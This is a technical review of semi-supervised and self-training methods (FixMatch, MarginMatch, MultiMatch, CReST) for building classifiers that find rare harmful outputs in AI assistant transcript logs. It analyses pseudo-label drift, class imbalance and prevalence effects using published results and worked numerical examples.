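FixMatch assesses each pseudo-label by the classifier's current confidence. *MarginMatch* (Sosea and Caragea, 2023), developed for images, also checks whether the classifier has favoured the same label throughout training. It uses the pseudo-margin, which is the raw score of the assigned class minus the highest raw score of any other class. With two classes, this is the log odds of the assigned class.

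Two transcripts might both now have a pseudo-margin of 3 for "harmful", equivalent to a probability of about 0.95. Over five passes, the first had margins of 3, −2, 2.5, −1.5 and 3, which average 1, while the second had a margin of 3 every time. FixMatch would accept both, but MarginMatch with a cut-off of 2 would accept only the second. The published method instead uses a moving average that Sosea and Caragea meant to favour recent passes, although their setting weights all passes almost equally.

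MarginMatch sets its cut-off for accepting pseudo-labels using examples it deliberately mislabels. It assigns 5% of the unlabelled examples to a class that does not exist and records their average margins during training. It accepts a pseudo-label only if its average margin is higher than 95% of those false ones. This should remove labels for which the classifier's predictions fluctuate during training. It is less likely to catch systematic errors, because a classifier that mistakes every mention of surveillance for a confirmed delusion will make the same mistake on every pass.

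On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, MarginMatch had an error rate of 36.97%, compared with 48.21% for FixMatch. FlexMatch, an earlier method that adjusts the threshold for each class, had already reduced the error to 39.99%. MarginMatch uses the same class thresholds, so its stability check and the changes that came with it account for only about three points of the improvement. On CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class, MarginMatch reduced the error only slightly, from FixMatch's 4.91% to 4.73%.

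MultiMatch adds agreement between classifiers. Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMatch*, designed it for text. It has several classification heads, small output layers that share one language model, and each head learns from the pseudo-labels of the others. With three heads, the other two determine how much a transcript counts in training the third:

| The other two heads | Weight of the transcript |
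|---|---|
| Both pass the stability check and agree | 1 |
| Only one passes the stability check | A chosen weight for hard examples |
| Both pass but disagree | 0 |
| Neither passes | 0 |

At least one of the two must also pass a confidence threshold that changes during training. The second row includes some difficult transcripts that a strict vote would exclude. Because the heads share a language model and its training data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent classifiers would be.

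MultiMatch gave the best result in 8 of 10 set-ups from five text datasets and ranked first among 21 methods. In highly imbalanced settings, it beat the second-best method by 3.26%.

### Results on prompts and responses

Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) applied all three methods to language model safety in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*. They knew of no earlier study that had done this. Sîrbu and Rebedea also worked on MultiMatch, so this is not an independent test of that method.

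Their data came from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and model responses with many adversarial examples. A GPT model generated about 85% of its training material. After filtering, they had 77,013 prompts for one task and 34,038 prompt-response pairs for the other. They kept the labels of 200 or 2,000 examples, half of them harmful, and treated the rest as unlabelled. The classifier was DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model by current standards, with 180 million parameters.

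They altered texts in two ways. One was backtranslation, which meant translating a text into Russian, German, French or Romanian and then back into English. In the other, two small uncensored language models replaced potentially harmful words and phrases with alternatives that kept the malicious intent, and lightly paraphrased the rest.

Each score is the F1 on the harmful class (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), averaged over three random choices of the labelled set. WildGuard is the test split of the collection that the training data came from. OAIMod, Aegis 2.0 and XSTest are separate datasets that test whether the classifier works on other data.

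For prompts, the scores were:

| Method | Alteration | WildGuard, 200 labels | OAIMod, 200 | Aegis 2.0, 200 | WildGuard, 2,000 labels | OAIMod, 2,000 | Aegis 2.0, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | None | 0.748 | 0.531 | 0.642 | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| FixMatch | Backtranslation | 0.746 | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.846 | 0.628 | 0.749 |
| MarginMatch | Backtranslation | 0.767 | 0.518 | 0.570 | 0.836 | 0.627 | 0.725 |
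| MultiMatch | Backtranslation | 0.780 | 0.547 | 0.571 | 0.840 | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| FixMatch | Language model | 0.783 | 0.544 | 0.670 | 0.854 | 0.595 | 0.776 |
| MarginMatch | Language model | 0.783 | 0.583 | 0.670 | 0.855 | 0.579 | 0.762 |
| MultiMatch | Language model | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.672 | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.776 |

With 200 labels and rewrites from the language models, all three methods beat supervised training on all three test sets. MultiMatch gained 4.7 points on WildGuard. With 2,000 labels it reached 0.856, close to the 0.870 of a classifier trained on every label. But on OAIMod, all six semi-supervised classifiers with 2,000 labels scored 3 to 8 points lower than supervised training.

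Responses are closer to the problem of finding harmful outputs, and here the gains on WildGuard were smaller:

| Method | Alteration | WildGuard, 200 labels | XSTest, 200 | Aegis 2.0, 200 | WildGuard, 2,000 labels | XSTest, 2,000 | Aegis 2.0, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | None | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.566 | 0.689 | 0.641 | 0.632 |
| FixMatch | Backtranslation | 0.610 | 0.630 | 0.640 | 0.693 | 0.550 | 0.621 |
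| MarginMatch | Backtranslation | 0.611 | 0.482 | 0.547 | 0.686 | 0.533 | 0.515 |
| MultiMatch | Backtranslation | 0.611 | 0.577 | 0.544 | 0.709 | 0.557 | 0.621 |
| FixMatch | Language model | 0.604 | 0.591 | 0.571 | 0.700 | 0.595 | 0.636 |
| MarginMatch | Language model | 0.588 | 0.469 | 0.505 | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.641 |
| MultiMatch | Language model | 0.607 | 0.563 | 0.538 | 0.704 | 0.672 | 0.683 |

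On WildGuard, using the unlabelled pairs added at most 2.5 points with 200 labels and 2.0 points with 2,000. Going from 200 labels to 2,000 improved the supervised classifier by 10.3 points, about four times the best gain from the unlabelled pairs. Even with all 34,038 labels, the classifier reached only 0.721, which suggests that the model itself limited performance.

Dinută and colleagues emphasise the gains of 7 to 8 points that FixMatch with backtranslation made on XSTest and Aegis 2.0 with 200 labels. But MarginMatch with backtranslation lost about 8 points on XSTest, and FixMatch with backtranslation lost 9 points there with 2,000 labels. Someone choosing a method in advance could easily have picked a combination that lowered the score.

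Across both tasks, semi-supervised training beat supervised training in 22 of 24 comparisons on WildGuard's own test set, but did worse in 28 of 48 on the other datasets. These comparisons are not independent, and each result averages only three runs, so some differences may be due to chance. Still, the pattern fits Dinută and colleagues' explanation for the OAIMod losses, which is that the unlabelled texts came from the same collection as the labelled ones, WildGuardMix, and may not have been diverse enough.

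Transfer may matter less to a developer than these results suggest, because the unlabelled transcripts come from the logs that the classifier will search. The labelled transcripts may come from elsewhere, such as red-teamers or synthetic generation.

The way texts were altered also had a large effect. With 200 labelled prompts, using language models to rewrite the texts improved FixMatch on Aegis 2.0 from 0.546 to 0.670. Dinută and colleagues found that backtranslation changed some texts too little and changed others completely when it went through languages such as Russian. With 200 labelled responses, backtranslation usually did better, which they attribute to noisy output from the small language models. A long conversation would presumably be even harder to rewrite without changing its label.

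### From balanced benchmarks to real logs

The main limit of this evidence is that harmful responses were far more common than in real logs, both in the labelled sets, which were half harmful, and in the unlabelled pool. The 1,000 harmful pairs in the larger labelled set alone make up 2.9% of the 34,038 pairs, so harmful responses were at least 29 times as common as in a log where 0.1% of responses are harmful. In such a log, the remaining 32,000 or so transcripts would contain about 32 harmful ones for self-training to find.

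F1, like precision, depends on prevalence. A classifier with 85% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.87 when half of the examples are positive, but only about 0.02 when 0.1% are. The benchmark scores therefore show only whether unlabelled data improved training in those conditions.

Pseudo-labels can also change the classifier's behaviour by shifting the balance of safe and harmful examples in its training set. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers, reports preliminary experiments in which doubling the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set made the classifier more permissive. Nearly all confident pseudo-labels from a real log would be "safe", so adding them could shift the balance much further.

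Dinută and colleagues also set aside 8,557 labelled prompts and 3,784 labelled pairs for validation. A developer with 200 expert labels has no validation set of comparable size for choosing between methods, thresholds and alterations.

### Earlier evidence from hate speech

An earlier study, *Unraveling the Dynamics of Semi-Supervised Hate Speech Detection* (Ludwig, Alves Pinto and colleagues, 2024), directly varied the share of harmful text in the unlabelled data. It used about 31,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The researchers trained a first classifier, the teacher, on 200 comments, half of them hateful. The teacher then assigned pseudo-labels to other comments, and a second classifier, the student, trained on both sets, which amounts to one round of the loop.

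The room for improvement was modest. With the 200 labels, macro-F1 was 0.67 under ordinary training and 0.69 under the better method used to train the teacher. With all the labels, it was 0.76. The student improved as the number of unlabelled comments rose from 200 to 20,000.

Ludwig and colleagues compared two ways of choosing pseudo-labels. Threshold selection kept every prediction with confidence above 0.80. Ratio selection kept the most confident 10% of predictions in each class. They tested both on sets of 1,000 unlabelled comments, with the hateful share ranging from 10% to 90% across sets.

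Threshold selection was fairly stable while hateful comments made up 10% to 50% of the set. Above 50%, it got much worse, and some students did worse than a classifier trained on the 200 labels alone. Ludwig and colleagues attribute this to the teacher, which was more confident and more accurate on normal comments even though it had trained on equal numbers of hateful and normal comments. When most comments were hateful, fewer predictions passed the threshold and a larger share of them were wrong. At lower shares, adding hateful comments also reduced the number and accuracy of the selected predictions, but a better balance between the classes made up for this.

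Ratio selection always kept the same number of pseudo-labels. It worked best when half of the comments were hateful, and got worse as that share rose or fell. Ludwig and colleagues think this was mainly due to the class mix of the pseudo-labels, because the student did not perform best when the pseudo-labels were most accurate.

They conclude that the number, accuracy and class mix of pseudo-labels have to be judged together. They recommend threshold selection when the labelled and unlabelled texts come from the same domain, where the teacher usually makes many confident predictions. They recommend ratio selection when the domains differ. A histogram of the teacher's confidence can help a developer choose between the two.

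Neither recommendation settles how to handle a rare harm, since even the lowest share in the experiment was a hundred times a prevalence of 0.1%. On a log with so few positives, threshold selection would probably produce many accurate negatives and hardly any correct positives. Ratio selection always produces some pseudo-positives, but they may be wrong. The classifier in the million-transcript example flagged 10,890 transcripts, of which 900 were positives. Even if it ranked all 900 first, taking the top 10% of its flags would give 1,089 pseudo-positives, of which 189 would be wrong.

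Ludwig and colleagues suggest adding known hate speech from public datasets to the unlabelled pool, because randomly collected text contains so little of it. A developer could similarly add transcripts found by keyword search or flagged by a language model, but these would leave out the kinds of harmful output that the search or model misses.

### Recent work on related problems

*LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) compared methods for sorting social media posts about disasters. A method that used pseudo-labels from a language model had the highest macro-F1 with 5 to 10 labels per class. With more labels, its advantage shrank and ordinary self-training became hard to beat. This suggests that ordinary self-training could work well for a developer with a few hundred labelled transcripts, although disaster posts are much shorter than most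 transcripts and their categories are easier to recognise.

Image research has also found that unlabelled data help less on unfamiliar material. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) tested classifiers that identify which system generated an image. One classifier repeatedly pseudo-labelled images at 90% confidence until no confident predictions remained. It did slightly better than a rival method on generators like those in its labelled data, but worse on harder ones such as Midjourney and Firefly. The researchers suggest that pseudo-labelling mainly reinforces patterns already present in the labelled examples. If the same holds for harmful outputs, it would improve detection of familiar forms of harm but help little with forms that the first search missed.

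Confidence is also less reliable when the unlabelled data differ from the labelled data. *C-Score* (2026) explains that the pseudo-labels may then be systematically misleading, so adding more of them would not average out the errors. According to *SemiScope* (2026), a paper on security tasks, self-training tends to assign ambiguous examples to the majority class and can make class imbalance worse. In a log of transcripts, the ambiguous examples would include many of the subtler harms.

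## Why does self-training drift when harmful outputs are rare?

Self-training uses a classifier's confident predictions as labels, even when they are wrong. Suppose a user describes being watched, the assistant gently questions the idea, and the first classifier wrongly gives the transcript a harm score of 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, the transcript enters the next round labelled "harmful". Training then pushes its score towards 1 and raises the scores of similar transcripts. One that previously scored 0.90 may now pass the threshold and add another wrong label. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this effect confirmation bias, because training on incorrect predictions makes the classifier more confident in them and the errors harder to correct later.

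They measured confirmation bias on CIFAR-10 by tracking a network's certainty about the images it misclassified. Without countermeasures, this certainty rose sharply during training. With 500 labelled images, pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 52.44%, compared with 43.64% for a network trained on the 500 labels alone. This comparison is only rough, because the second network also had stronger safeguards against overfitting. With 4,000 labels, the error rate of pseudo-labelling fell to 11.40%. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become scarcer.

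Confirmation bias can cause self-training drift, in which the classifier moves away from the experts' definition of harm even though the logs have not changed. Arazo and colleagues chose to study classes of equal size. When harm is rare, most of the transcripts pseudo-labelled harmful can actually be harmless, most of the harmful transcripts can be pseudo-labelled harmless, and the classifier can stop detecting less familiar kinds of harm.

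### Contaminated pseudo-positives

In the log of 1,000,000 transcripts with 1,000 positives, suppose a threshold flags 500 of the positives and 0.1% of the negatives, or 999 transcripts. Only about one third of the 1,499 pseudo-positives are then correct. Adding 50 expert-labelled positives raises the correct share to only 36%.

We can rearrange the precision formula to find the false-positive rate that a developer needs. For a required precision p, recall r and prevalence π, the false-positive rate f must satisfy

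f ≤ rπ(1 − p) / [p(1 − π)].

For 90% precision at 50% recall and a prevalence of 0.1%, this gives (0.5 × 0.001 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.999), or about 0.0056%. The threshold can admit only 55 of the 999,000 negatives. The same requirement is far easier to meet on a balanced benchmark:

| Prevalence | Highest false-positive rate for 90% precision at 50% recall | Negatives per false positive |
|---|---|---|
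| 50% | 5.6% | 18 |
| 10% | 0.62% | 160 |
| 1% | 0.056% | 1,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.0056% | 18,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.00056% | 180,000 |

To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was below 0.0056%, experts would have to read about 54,000 random negatives and find that the classifier had flagged none of them. Checking precision instead would take far fewer labels, since a random sample of 100 pseudo-positives would easily distinguish a precision of one third from one of 90%.

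The threshold selects the negatives that look most like positives, so the 999 wrong pseudo-positives tend to share features with the 500 correct ones. In many of the wrong ones, a user may describe surveillance and the assistant may respond well. The next classifier can fit both groups by detecting talk of surveillance, and most of its training examples no longer require it to use the assistant's reply. The expert labels do separate harmful replies from good ones, but there are few of them. If the wrong pseudo-positives had nothing in common, the classifier might still learn the pattern in the correct ones.

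Contamination can also occur when one class is more varied than the other. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Balanced Deep Representation Distributions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied text classifiers that compare a text's representation, the list of numbers a language model computes for it, with a direction for each class. They found that how widely texts spread around these directions differed more between classes in semi-supervised training than in supervised training. A boundary that doesn't account for this difference mislabels too many texts from the more varied class.

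Ordinary transcripts will probably be more varied than the known positives, because they range from recipes to computer code. Suppose that, on a single scale, the class centres are 10 units apart, with a standard deviation of 3 for negatives and 1 for positives. A boundary halfway between the centres puts 4.8% of negatives on the harmful side. Moving it to 7.5 units from the negative centre, which is 2.5 standard deviations from each centre, cuts this to 0.6%. Li and colleagues make a similar adjustment by rescaling the classes to have equal spread. Even at 0.6%, the log would produce about 6,200 false positives. Their method estimates the spreads partly from pseudo-labelled texts, so wrong pseudo-labels can distort the adjustment.

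### Collapse towards the common class

A stricter threshold labels fewer negatives as positive but misses more positives. Suppose it flags 200 of the 1,000 positives and 50 negatives, for a precision of 80%. If all the remaining transcripts become pseudo-negatives, the next classifier trains on the other 800 positives as if they were harmless.

Overall accuracy hides this failure. Of the 999,750 pseudo-negatives, 99.92% are correct, but four in five harmful transcripts have the wrong label. If the next classifier cannot tell the 200 flagged positives from the 800 others, it will learn to score them all at about 0.2, and none will pass a threshold of 0.95. In practice, the classifier can usually reproduce part of the old boundary, so the collapse may take several rounds.

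Leaving uncertain transcripts unlabelled, as the loop with two thresholds does, reduces the number of positives mislabelled as harmless. Suppose the loop labels only the lowest-scoring 90% of the log as harmless, and that group contains 5% of the positives. The number of mislabelled positives then falls from 800 to 50. However, those 50 are the positives that look least like the harm in the experts' examples.

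Self-training can make a classifier worse at recognising rare classes. In *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning with Bias Adaptive Classifier*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested FixMatch, a self-training method, on images. The largest labelled class was 100 times the size of the smallest, but the labelled and unlabelled images together were balanced. On the two rarest labelled classes, FixMatch did worse than a network trained on the labelled images alone. The researchers explain that a classifier trained on imbalanced data tends to mistake rare classes for common ones, so its pseudo-labels make the training data even more imbalanced.

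If a developer starts with a balanced labelled set but an imbalanced log, the first classifier will tend to flag too much of the log, so contamination is the more likely problem early on. Collapse becomes more likely once hundreds of thousands of pseudo-negatives enter training. A small set of mostly correct pseudo-positives can still be useful. The rebalancing method CReST relies on the finding that pseudo-labels for rare classes can be precise.

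### Narrowing to familiar harms

A classifier can also stop detecting whole kinds of harm while its overall results barely change. In a hypothetical version of the log, 600 positives confirm delusions about spying, 300 confirm beliefs about secret messages, and 100 endorse imaginary scientific discoveries. The first classifier catches 60% of the spying cases, 40% of the secret-message cases and 20% of the discovery cases, because most of the expert-labelled positives were about spying.

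Assume also that all unflagged transcripts become pseudo-negatives. Most spying cases then have the right pseudo-label, while most cases of the other two kinds have the wrong one. Suppose that in each round, recall for a kind rises by ten percentage points if most of its cases had the right pseudo-label, and halves otherwise. Assume 50 false positives in every round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
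|---|---|---|---|
| Spying, of 600 | 360 | 420 | 480 |
| Secret messages, of 300 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| Imaginary discoveries, of 100 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| All positives caught | 500 | 490 | 515 |
| Total flagged | 550 | 540 | 565 |
| Precision | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Recall stays close to 50% and precision does not change, but spying's share of the detected positives grows from 72% to 93%. The classifier loses three quarters of its recall on other kinds of harmful output.

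The rule behind these numbers is made up, and real training could have the opposite result. The classifier could still learn to link spying and secret messages from transcripts that contain both, if those transcripts get the right pseudo-labels. A later section covers experiments on missed subgroups.

### Warning signs without labels

A developer can track the share of transcripts flagged in each round without more labels. A rapid increase suggests contamination, and a fall towards zero suggests collapse. With a plausible upper limit on prevalence, the developer can also calculate an upper limit on precision. If the log contains at most 1,000 positives and the classifier flags 1,499 transcripts, its precision cannot exceed 67%. But the flagged share does not reveal the problem in the narrowing example, because it varies only between 540 and 565 per million.

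Counting the transcripts that enter and leave the pseudo-positives reveals more than tracking the total. If the same 50 false positives remain throughout and each kind of harm either only gains or only loses flagged cases, 60 transcripts enter in the second round and 70 leave, but the total falls by only ten. Successful self-training also causes turnover when it finds new examples, so someone has to read the transcripts that entered and left. Those that left are especially worth reading because they may belong to a kind of harm that the classifier is becoming worse at detecting.

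Scores moving towards 0 and 1 indicate that the classifier is growing more confident, but not whether that confidence is justified. Arazo and colleagues could measure certainty in wrong predictions because they knew the true label of every image. A developer sees only the combined distribution of scores for right and wrong predictions, which may look the same whether the classifier is improving or becoming more certain of its mistakes.

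No summary of the classifier's own outputs can show how many pseudo-labels are wrong. Experts can estimate the error rate among the pseudo-positives from a modest sample, but the pseudo-negatives are much harder to check because so few of them are harmful. In the collapse example, only one in about 1,250 is.

### What theory says about self-training

Self-training relies on the assumption that similar transcripts tend to share a label. Amini and colleagues describe a version of this assumption in which the boundary between classes runs through a region with few examples. Some self-training methods choose their threshold using a mathematical bound on the classifier's errors, which is tight when most errors are close to the boundary. Confirmation bias weakens this approach by producing confident errors far from the boundary.

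*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) proves that self-training can reach high accuracy if each class has a property called expansion. Roughly, any small group of examples in a class must have neighbours in the same class outside the group, so that correct labels can spread. The theory defines neighbours through small alterations, like those FixMatch uses. Training must also encourage the classifier to give an example and its altered copies the same label, and the classes must be well separated, with few neighbours across the boundary.

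Both conditions may fail when harms are rare. Expansion fails if delusions about spying and delusions about imaginary discoveries form separate groups with no cases in between. Low prevalence makes this more likely, because a finite log may contain none of the few connecting cases. Separation is also harder to achieve, because even if only 0.2% of negatives are close neighbours of positives, that is about 2,000 transcripts, twice the number of positives. A guarantee of high overall accuracy also doesn't ensure that the classifier finds any positives.

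Amini and colleagues describe another result with a similar limitation. If a linear classifier's initial error is below a fixed constant, self-training can bring it close to the best possible error rate. The theorem covers classes of equal size, for which a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a classifier that labels every output harmless would have an error rate of 0.1% and contribute no pseudo-positives.

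The survey also reports a guarantee that self-training will not make the first linear classifier worse if the label errors follow Massart noise, meaning that every example's label has a probability below one half of being wrong. A classifier that labels every well-handled conversation about surveillance as harmful breaks this condition, because it is wrong about all of them.

#### A model with unequal classes

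Takahashi (2022) studied class imbalance directly in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*. The model represents the two classes as round clouds of points centred on opposite sides of the origin. A linear classifier scores each point by adding a constant, called the bias, to a weighted sum of its coordinates. Each round of self-training uses a new batch of unlabelled data.

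The expected error rate is

πH((m + B)/s) + (1 − π)H((m − B)/s),

where π is the share of positives and B is the bias. The quantity m measures how far the weights separate the two centres, s is the spread of scores within each class, and H(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Missed positives make up the first term and false positives the second.

Takahashi found that with classes of equal size and many rounds, self-training performed nearly as well as supervised training on the same amount of data with true labels. When the class sizes were unequal, self-training still improved on the initial classifier but performed much worse than supervised training. Many small updates could make the direction of the boundary nearly ideal, but the weights could grow too large relative to the bias, which put the boundary in the wrong position.

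The error formula shows how much this can reduce precision when a harm is rare. With a bias of zero, the boundary lies halfway between the clouds, and 2.3% of each class falls on the wrong side if m/s is 2. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the classifier would flag 977 positives and about 22,700 negatives in the million-transcript log, for a precision of 4%. Total errors are lowest when B/s is about −1.73. The classifier then flags 608 positives and 97 negatives, for a precision of 86%, but still ranks transcripts in the same order.

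In Takahashi's calculations, self-training came close to supervised performance, even with substantial imbalance, when it kept the initial classifier's bias throughout training and moved gradually from soft to hard pseudo-labels. But these calculations assume that the labelled and unlabelled data have the same share of positives. If the initial classifier was trained on a balanced subset, keeping its bias would preserve a boundary meant for equal classes. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the developer would have to subtract about 6.9 from the classifier's log odds before self-training, which requires an estimate of prevalence.

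These calculations use the replica method from statistical physics, which gives predictions rather than rigorous proofs. The predictions agreed well with simulations, including some in which the smaller class made up 40% of the data, which is still far above 0.1%.

The theory also describes a limit in which the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together. *A Large Dimensional Analysis of Multi-task Semi-Supervised Learning* (Léger and Couillet, 2024) states a standard assumption for such limits: each class keeps a fixed, positive share of the data, so the number of positives grows without bound. This is very different from the situation of a developer who has 50 labelled positives and a language model that represents each transcript with hundreds of numbers.

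Theoretical results may also assume a steady supply of new data. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) analyses self-training with a new unlabelled batch in each round and compares it with repeated use of the same data. Splitting the million-transcript log into ten batches would give each round only about 100 positives. Reusing the whole log keeps all 1,000 available in every round, but it also repeats the same misleading transcripts.

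### Keeping expert labels in every round

Arazo and colleagues tested two remedies that do not change the balance between classes. The first put at least 16 images with true labels in every training batch of 100. With 500 labels among 50,000 images, a random batch would average only one. The second, mixup, discourages extreme confidence by training the network on blends of two examples, with their labels blended in the same proportions. A blend of 70% harmful and 30% harmless would have a label of 0.7.

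| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With few labels, the two remedies worked much better together than separately. They were less effective in another network, a Wide ResNet, whose error rate was still 29.50% with 500 labels. It fitted wrong pseudo-labels while failing to learn the labelled images properly. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and more image alterations reduced the error rate to 10.94%.

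All these versions also included a penalty that pushed the network's average predictions towards equal class shares, which was correct for CIFAR-10. In a log with two classes, the same penalty would push the classifier to label half of the transcripts harmful, so the developer would have to replace the equal shares with an estimate of how common harmful transcripts are.

Expert labels have to be repeated even more often when the log is large. With 500 labels and a million unlabelled transcripts, only about one in twenty random batches of 100 would contain an expert label. Including 16 in every batch would repeat each label about 380 times in one pass through the log. The classifier could memorise them, and Arazo and colleagues saw error rise from 13.68% to 19.40% when they increased the minimum number of labelled images per batch from 16 to 64. Using a smaller sample of the log in each round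 would reduce this repetition.

Mixup is also harder to apply to transcripts than to images. Words cannot be averaged like pixels, so the developer would have to blend the language model's internal representations. If examples were paired at random at a prevalence of 0.1%, almost every positive would be mixed with a negative, and the classifier would rarely train on a purely positive example unless the developer also included unmixed ones.

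Amini and colleagues describe another way to protect the expert labels, using a network with two output layers. One layer learns only from the expert labels and assigns the pseudo-labels, while the other learns from the pseudo-labels. Errors in the pseudo-labels then cannot directly change the layer that assigns them, but they can still change the parts of the network that both layers share.

### Restarting, voting and stopping

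*Combating Confirmation Bias* (2023) lists resetting the model's parameters after each iteration as one remedy that earlier researchers used. For a text classifier, this would mean restarting from the pretrained language model before each round. But in the contamination example, the restarted classifier would still train on 999 wrong pseudo-positives.

*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* found that pseudo-labels from clustering helped more when they were added earlier in training, which suggests improving the pseudo-labels early. Clusters of transcripts may reflect topic more than harm, but the result is a good reason to check the first pseudo-positives before training on them.

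Pseudo-labels can also come from a vote among several classifiers. Suppose three classifiers each have 50% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and a transcript becomes a pseudo-positive when at least two flag it. If their predictions are all independent given the true label, the vote still selects 500 positives and about three negatives, for a precision of 99%. If the three make identical predictions, precision remains one third.

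Even a small overlap in the three classifiers' errors lowers the precision of voting. If all three share 10% of each classifier's false positives and the rest are independent, precision is about 83%. Reaching 90% requires a shared portion of no more than about 5%. Classifiers trained on the same expert labels are unlikely to be that independent, so the gains that Ghosh and colleagues found from averaging image networks do not show that voting would remove the errors among a log's pseudo-positives.

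Early stopping limits the damage by keeping the classifier from the round with the best test results. It would have helped in the FixMatch experiment with light alterations, where accuracy collapsed after an early peak. When harms are rare, the test set may have too few positives to identify the best round. If a random test set has 50 positives and true recall is 50%, chance alone can move measured recall by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

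A single recall figure would also not show the narrowing in the earlier example, however large the test set. Measuring recall separately for each kind of harm would be more useful. With 15 test positives about secret messages, the expected number caught would fall from six in the first round to one or two in the third. Recall can only be measured this way for kinds of harm that the experts have already found.

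### Representations learned without labels

A classifier may be less vulnerable to drift if it learns useful features before it sees any pseudo-labels. Self-supervised learning trains a model on a task built from the data itself, such as predicting missing words. *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (Liu, HaoChen and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with supervised learning on image collections. In the most imbalanced collection, the most common class had 400 times as many images as the rarest. Imbalance harmed the self-supervised features less than the supervised ones in every configuration tested.

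They explain this with a simplified example in which one feature separates two common classes, while a second feature varies within both and identifies a rare third class. Supervised learning tends not to learn the second feature, because it doesn't help separate the common classes. Self-supervised learning can learn it from the common examples. In transcripts, the second feature might be whether the assistant agrees with the user. That varies across conversations about cooking, software and politics, so a model could learn it without seeing many confirmed delusions.

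A developer could train a language model further on the unlabelled logs, then freeze it and self-train only a small classifier on top. Wrong pseudo-labels could then move the classifier's boundary but not erase features from the language model's representation. Selecting pseudo-positives would still require a very low false-positive rate.

To compare the representations on the original classes, Liu and colleagues trained the final classifiers on large, balanced, fully labelled image collections, so the experiments do not show how well this would work with few labels. For CIFAR-10, they used 50,000 labelled images, 5,000 in each class. A developer with 50 labelled positives may have too few examples to train a classifier to use the right feature, even if the representation contains it.

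## How do rebalancing methods select and weight pseudo-labels?

Rebalancing methods try to keep the common class from dominating self-training. Some change how many pseudo-labels of each class enter training or how much weight each one gets, while others change the pseudo-labels themselves. Most come from image research, which usually aims to recognise every class equally well. A developer searching large logs for one harmful output instead needs very high accuracy on harmless transcripts, because even a small loss there produces thousands of false positives.

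### CReST

In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) tested FixMatch, which trains on lightly and heavily altered copies of each example. They used a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, meaning the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. FixMatch recognised 98.5% of test images from the most common class but only 8.4% of those from the rarest. When it did assign an image to the rarest class, it was right 97.7% of the time. Wei and colleagues reasoned that such pseudo-labels, though few, could safely play a larger part in training.

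But this precision comes from a test set with equal numbers of each class. With 1,000 test images per class, the figures correspond to 84 correct assignments and 2 wrong ones among the 9,000 images of other classes, a false-positive rate of about 0.02%. At the same rates, a classifier would flag 84 positives and about 222 negatives in the million-transcript log, for a precision of 27%. Two errors are too few to estimate the false-positive rate well, however.

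CReST trains in rounds:

1. Train FixMatch, or another semi-supervised method, on the labelled and unlabelled examples.
2. Use the resulting classifier to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled example.
3. Keep a share of the pseudo-labels in each class, taking the most confident first. The rarer the class, the larger the share.
4. Add these to the original labelled examples and train again.

To set the shares, rank the L classes from largest to smallest, and let N_l be the number of labelled examples in class l. The share of class l's pseudo-labels that CReST keeps is

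μ_l = (N_{L+1−l} / N₁)^α.

The index L + 1 − l pairs each class with the one in the opposite position in the ranking. For the smallest class, the numerator is the size of the largest class, so the share is 1. The exponent α controls how strongly the rule favours rare classes.

With two classes, negatives are class 1 and positives are class 2. Suppose the labelled set has 1,000 negatives for each positive and α is 1/3, the value that Wei and colleagues used for FixMatch on CIFAR-10. Then

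- share of pseudo-positives kept = (N₁ / N₁)^(1/3) = 1
- share of pseudo-negatives kept = (N₂ / N₁)^(1/3) = (1/1,000)^(1/3) = 0.1.

CReST would therefore keep all the pseudo-positives and a tenth of the pseudo-negatives. In the earlier example of collapse, a strict threshold flagged 200 positives and 50 negatives, and the other 999,750 transcripts became pseudo-negatives. The exponent determines how many of these remain:

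| Exponent α | Pseudo-negatives kept | Number kept | Per pseudo-positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 999,750 | 3,999 |
| 1/3 | 10% | 99,975 | 400 |
| 1/2 | 3.2% | 31,600 | 126 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 7,900 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 4 |

An exponent of 1/3 still leaves 400 pseudo-negatives for each pseudo-positive. An exponent of 0.7, which Wei and colleagues used on a larger image collection, leaves 32. That is closer to the ratio of about 20 negatives per positive that gave nearly all the benefit in the variance calculation for the first labelled set.

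Keeping only the most confident pseudo-negatives should also exclude most of the 800 positives that the threshold missed, since these probably score higher than recipes or computer code. This protects against collapse, but it also removes the harmless transcripts that look most like harm. Those are the most informative negatives, so experts would have to supply some of them.

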